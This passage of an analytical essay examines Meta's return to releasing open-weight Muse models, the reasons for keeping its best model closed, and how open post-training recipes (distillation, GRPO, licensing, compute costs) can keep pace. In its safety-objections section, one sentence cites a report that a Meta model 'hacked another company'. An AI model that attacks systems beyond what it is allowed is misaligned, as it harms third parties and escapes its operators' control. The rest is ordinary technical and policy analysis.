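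The commercial explanation fits the order of releases better. Meta opened a small model and then an older large one, while selling access to its best. It now charges developers and subscribers, a business it didn't have to protect in 2024. Zuckerberg also wrote in the August essay that competitors copy innovations within months and that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". He was discussing America's lead over other countries, but the same reasoning applies to Meta's lead over OpenAI. The cost of the rebuild adds to the pressure to charge, though Meta could still afford to give models away if it thought that served its business better. PPC Land puts Meta's advertising revenue at $59.36 billion in a single quarter.

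The commercial explanation doesn't account for Meta releasing a model as large as Muse Spark Open, but competition with China helps explain it. Chinese developers have dominated open-weight AI over the past couple of years. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Unveils New 'Open' AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) names Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM as the leaders that Meta was trying to match. Meta can't use a closed model to win over developers who want one they can download. Wang told reporters that he expects open source to dominate the industry and wants it to stay centred in the United States. According to Kitson, Wang even expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and would welcome it. But if competing with China were Meta's main concern, it would have opened Muse Wonder, which would have been a much stronger challenger.

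Kitson also suggests that Meta's approach suits the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open source models from some documentation duties. The exemption probably had little influence on the larger releases, because it does not cover models that pose systemic risk and so, as Constantin points out, does not extend to frontier models.

Most likely, commercial interest determined which models Meta kept closed, and Chinese competition led it to release a large one at all. Safety probably mattered less than Meta's statements imply, at least up to Muse Spark Open. It could matter more for later models, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether it did, because a company will keep its best model closed whether it wants to sell it or is afraid to release it.

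### Objections from both sides

People who favour open models doubted that Meta meant what it said in August. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) presented the announcement as another change of direction in a struggling strategy. TechTarget's *Zuckerberg's manifesto* found it hard to be very confident that Meta would or could deliver, because the company had seemingly abandoned open models earlier in the year. Meta has since partly answered these doubts by releasing both promised models, one of them late.

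The more serious complaint is that Zuckerberg's argument applies to Meta too. He wrote that the most dangerous scenario would be leading labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". Two months later, Meta withheld the weights of its own best model. The Cato Institute (2026) had already asked whether Meta would follow the principles it advocated.

Customers can use Muse Wonder, but that gives them access to the model, not control over it. Zuckerberg himself drew this distinction in 2024, when he complained about depending on Apple. Meta would presumably say that it is not keeping the model for itself, since customers can use it, and the promises in the essay are mostly about free or cheap access, with much less about open weights. But if the worry is that a few companies hold too much power, renting out the model leaves most of that power with those companies.

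The safety objection to the essay is that spreading powerful models more widely also spreads the means to do harm. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted in their headline that the essay came days after a Meta model had "hacked another company". Zuckerberg argues that delaying American models "even by a month" could let foreign ones get ahead. Instead, he would have labs give the government early versions of models still in training, so that its engineers can find and fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets access to the models.

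That might work for cyberattacks, where people can fix a fault soon after finding it, but it is less convincing for biology. Zuckerberg accepts that there is little precedent for judging the biological risk, and proposes tighter control of dangerous materials, faster approval of treatments and a change of strategy "if we begin to see harmful examples". A company that sees such an example can change its strategy for a closed model the same day, but other people will already have copies of an open model on their computers.

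His warning about foreign competitors is also in tension with releasing open weights. If a two-month lead is as valuable as he says, publishing a model gives part of that lead to every foreign lab. Meta has dealt with this by releasing only models it has already surpassed, which protects its lead but gives up much of the balance of power promised in the essay.

Some critics wanted the leading companies to slow down together, an idea known as pacing the frontier. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued that Muse Wonder ended any hope of this, because such an agreement fails if one company refuses to join, and Zuckerberg wants to go faster. She also questioned whether the idea had ever been realistic. Keeping the weights closed does not address this concern, because a closed frontier model pressures rivals to speed up as much as an open one does, and perhaps more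 if it takes their paying customers.

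## What Meta's shift means for open post-training recipes

Meta has resumed releasing weights, but has not resumed explaining how it trains its models. A team that wants to copy Muse Spark's post-training has a few blog posts and model cards to work from, rather than a long paper like the one for Llama 3.1.

### What Meta has disclosed since Llama 3

In the blog post introducing Llama 4, Meta said it had changed the order of post-training to light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from responses it writes during training, then light DPO. Meta explained that heavy SFT and DPO could constrain the model too much and limit its exploration during reinforcement learning. It therefore had Llama models rate the difficulty of its SFT examples and dropped more than half of them as too easy, or 95% for Behemoth, the largest model. These are useful hints for somebody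 who already runs a similar pipeline, but Meta gave no data mix, learning rates or description of the rewards.

Meta disclosed even less about Muse Spark. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta needed less than a tenth of the compute to match Llama 4 Maverick, and that its reinforcement learning penalised long reasoning, which encourages the model to solve problems in fewer words. For version 1.2, Meta wrote that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*), used more varied training environments and trained the model together with its coding tool. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a software project with tests, where the model acts and a program scores the result. Meta didn't describe its environments or say how many it had.

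Muse Spark Open has the same base model as the closed Muse Spark 1.3, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Any improvement between the two therefore came from later training, which Meta has not shared. Meta says little about the open version's training beyond the added safety stage. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that this stage lowered the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of many tests, by about one point.

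Muse Glimmer has the fullest account of the Muse models, and it still fits in a paragraph. Verdict summarises three phases:

1. In pre-training, Glimmer learned from the output probabilities of Muse Spark (logit distillation), on a similar data mix.
2. In mid-training, Meta added longer documents, more agent tasks and richer examples of reasoning.
3. In post-training, Meta combined SFT with on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning.

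The *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF* model card adds that Meta used SFT and reinforcement learning for safety too, with penalties for breaking its policies. But the card has far more detail on how to run the model than on how to train one.

| | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of post-training steps | Yes | In outline | Partly | No |
| Data mix in percentages | Yes | No | No | No |
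| Main training settings | Yes | No | No | No |
| Weights from before post-training | Yes | Yes | Not among the listed files | Not mentioned at launch |

The last row may matter most to people who develop recipes. With Llama 3.1, they could start from the base model and do all of the post-training themselves. With Muse Glimmer, they start from a model that Meta has already post-trained in ways they can't see. They can still improve it, but if a new method works well, they will have trouble telling how much Meta's training contributed.

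### Learning from a closed teacher

In ordinary pre-training, a model sees one correct next word at each point in a text. In logit distillation, it sees the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible next word, and training brings its own probabilities closer to those:

loss = Σ p(teacher) × log [p(teacher) ÷ p(student)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which for Muse Glimmer has 202,048 entries. If the teacher assigns a probability of 90% to "Canberra" and 7% to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the student learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a plausible wrong one. This gives the student much more information per word than the text alone.

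This method has a gap. The student practises on text that somebody else wrote, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the response and the teacher rate each word of it:

score of a word = log p(teacher) − log p(student)

If the student chose a word with probability 0.5 and the teacher would have chosen it with probability 0.01, the score is log 0.02, or about −3.9, so training makes the word less likely. The teacher scores every word, whereas reinforcement learning with a checkable answer might give one reward for a solution of several thousand words.

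Both methods need the teacher's probabilities, and a paid interface that returns only text doesn't supply them. When Meta released Glimmer in August 2026, Glimmer's teacher model was closed, so nobody outside Meta could have repeated the first phase. Meta had done something similar with Llama 4, whose Maverick model learned partly from the unreleased Behemoth.

Since October, outsiders have had the weights of Muse Spark Open, a close relative of Glimmer's teacher, Muse Spark. A well-funded team could now try the distillation steps, although matching probabilities word by word is much easier if the two models share a vocabulary. But the team could not make the teacher. Most of Glimmer's knowledge came from Muse Spark, so a recipe that starts with the finished teacher omits most of the work needed to produce Glimmer. The team also could not trace a fault in the student back to the data that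 caused it in the teacher.

Distillation gave Meta a decent small model. In Meta's own tests, Glimmer is mostly ahead of Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.6, but Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* points out that Glimmer is slightly behind on the independent Artificial Analysis index.

### How open recipes moved past Llama 3

Open post-training recipes have drawn heavily on Meta's work. For *Tülu 3* (2024), the nonprofit research institute Ai2 started from Llama 3.1's pre-trained weights and kept Meta's sequence of SFT then DPO. It added a third stage that trained the model on maths problems and precise instructions, using a method it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

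At first the new stage helped only a little, and much less than DPO had. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school maths and from 42.0% to 43.7% on harder competition problems.

DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how far the idea could go. In *DeepSeek-R1*, it took a large pre-trained model, skipped SFT altogether and rewarded the model mainly for correct answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek used GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem:

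advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all 16 are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is a good reason to drop easy prompts, as Meta did for Llama 4.

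The Llama 3 method also used checkable answers, but only to pick examples for the model to imitate. GRPO trains the model on its failed attempts too, and uses new attempts as the model improves. It needs no human judgments for tasks with checkable answers. Meta had withheld its human preference data in 2024, so GRPO made one of the biggest gaps in the Llama 3 recipe less important.

DeepSeek then finetuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions. Two started from Llama weights and four from Qwen. The larger Llama version solved 70.0% of the AIME problems.

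Researchers at Meta also helped to improve the new method. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (October 2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing which design choices matter. They found that a model's pass rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ [1 + (C½ ÷ C)ᴮ]

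C is the compute spent so far, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C½ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A team with little money can use the formula to compare two methods by running each briefly, fitting the curves and dropping the method with the lower ceiling.

Some choices raised the ceiling. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 52% to 61%. Many others, such as how to normalise the advantages, mostly changed how quickly the model reached its ceiling. The team combined the best choices into one recipe and ran it for 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model. The result was close to the curve they had fitted to the first half of the run. Their recipe also stops using a prompt once the model solves it at least 90% of the time. Meta had described the same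 kind of filtering in its Llama 4 post without giving a threshold.

So Meta's researchers were still publishing useful methods after Zuckerberg's 2025 letter. But the study is mostly about maths, with some code, and offers much less help with the long agent tasks that Meta emphasises for Muse.

Other developers now publish most of the complete recipes. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (November 2025) no longer depends on Llama. Ai2 trained it from scratch and released the data, code and intermediate weights for every stage. In December 2025, Nvidia promised to release its Nemotron 3 models with their training software, recipes and all the data it has the right to share, and it published a library of training environments alongside the first model. In January 2026, the American start-up Arcee released its 400-billion-parameter Trinity Large, including a version saved before training on any instruction data.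 Recipe developers want this kind of starting point, which Meta no longer seems to offer.

Chinese developers usually keep their data private but describe their methods in some detail. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports generating more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 difficult prompts, and using over 10% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training. Xiaomi disclosed enough about its newer MiMo-V2.6 Pro for Raschka to write about its agent tasks, reward signals and large reinforcement learning batches.

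### Who may train on a model's outputs

Many open recipes use a strong model to write training examples, so they depend on what that model's licence allows people to do with its outputs. The licences for Llama 2 and the first Llama 3 barred people from using outputs to train other models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that people may do this from Llama 3.1 on if they credit Llama.

Meta's Llama 3.1 licence requires anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama or its outputs to give credit by putting "Llama" at the start of the model's name. Ai2 complied with "Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B", while DeepSeek put the word near the end, in "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B".

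Of the two Muse releases, Muse Glimmer has the more permissive licence, Apache 2.0, and Meta lists generating training data for other models among its intended uses. Muse Spark Open is a much better teacher, but it has a custom licence. Lambert, lead author of *Tülu 3*, reads its conditions as covering the model's outputs and anything derived from them, and finds it legally unclear whether people can safely use the model to generate synthetic data.

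This is a bigger problem for open projects than for companies. The licence lets a company use Muse Spark Open internally. Open projects publish their datasets for others to train on, and those users might inherit a required "Built with" label and a ban on military and critical infrastructure uses. A careful project would probably choose a different teacher, such as R1, which DeepSeek released under the MIT licence with express permission for distillation.

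The licence also has a revenue limit, and published accounts of it conflict. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has taken in more than $20 million over 12 months. Lambert puts the limit at $20 million a month across a company's whole business. A hosting company with revenue of $60 million a year would be well over Riley's limit but far below Lambert's, so it would need to check the licence itself. Neither version would affect a university that only wants to train a model.

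Many people may ignore the terms. Lambert notes that almost nobody complied with earlier labelling rules, and expects Meta to pursue only egregious violations. That is probably right, but a project that others build on has more to lose if Meta enforces the terms more strictly.

### Can open recipes keep pace without Meta?

One reason for optimism is that within six months of Meta's Llama 3 paper, Ai2 and DeepSeek had published a better method for reasoning, and neither needed Meta to explain it. Llama's weights mattered in 2024 because few other strong models were available to build on, but now there are many. By Lambert's count, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models were better than the best Western ones before Muse Spark Open and another American model arrived in October 2026.

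Small experiments are also affordable. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) estimates that one Nvidia H100 chip is enough for SFT on Glimmer with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Eight chips are enough for full SFT, or for LoRA with GRPO at a reasonable speed. A university group can rent that many chips. If it finds a better loss or way to choose prompts, others can test the change on larger models.

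The pessimistic case is that a paper can't provide the computing power a modern recipe requires. Full reinforcement learning on Glimmer, a small model, usually takes more than eight chips. Standard full finetuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so Muse Spark Open would need about 13 terabytes, enough to fill more than 160 H100s before they processed any text. Ai2 extended the reinforcement learning of its 32-billion-parameter Olmo model by running 224 GPUs for another 21 days, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that run would cost roughly $226,000, and developing a recipe takes many runs.

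Environments may be an even greater obstacle. A reader can copy a formula from DeepSeek's report but would have to build their own 1,800 environments. Meta can also draw on a coding product with real users. Meta's training data for Glimmer included information from its own products and outside suppliers, which no other team could collect.

Open post-training recipes also rely on other models as teachers, because learning from a stronger model can work better than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. Finetuning the same Qwen model on examples from DeepSeek's own larger model gave 72.6%. Even Olmo 3, whose data is fully public, trained on preference pairs in which the better response came from one Qwen model and the worse from a much smaller one. Others can repeat that training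 with the published data, but they can't recreate the Qwen models that wrote the responses.

Teacher models may also become harder to use. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. A ban on distilling closed models would still allow distillation from open ones. But Alibaba or DeepSeek could stop releasing weights, as Meta did for a time, which would leave open projects to learn from ageing models.

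The pessimists are more persuasive about the largest models, and the optimists about methods. Publishing a good idea still costs little, and several organisations do it, but most of them can't afford to show that the idea works on frontier models.

### How far behind open models are

Raschka's December 2026 comparison, based on Artificial Analysis scores, puts the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports a larger gap in cybersecurity than Raschka's overall figure for Kimi.

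These figures compare released weights, regardless of what the developers disclosed about training. Kimi's three-month figure reflects how good a model users can download. It doesn't measure how good a model researchers could build from published instructions, which is more relevant to open recipes.

Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 76.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.5% on AIME 2025, against 80.8% and 70.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3 model of the same size, which had come out almost seven months earlier. On these tests, the fully open model was about seven months behind the open-weight one, which was itself behind the closed frontier. This is a rough estimate based on a year-old comparison of small models on maths, where checkable answers are easy to find.

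A newer result suggests that the gap is wide for agent work. Riley reports scores on JobBench, a test of agents, of 61.8 for Muse Spark Open and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Nvidia shares far more about how it trains its models than Meta now does. Meta chose the tests and published the scores, and one benchmark is weak evidence, but selection alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.
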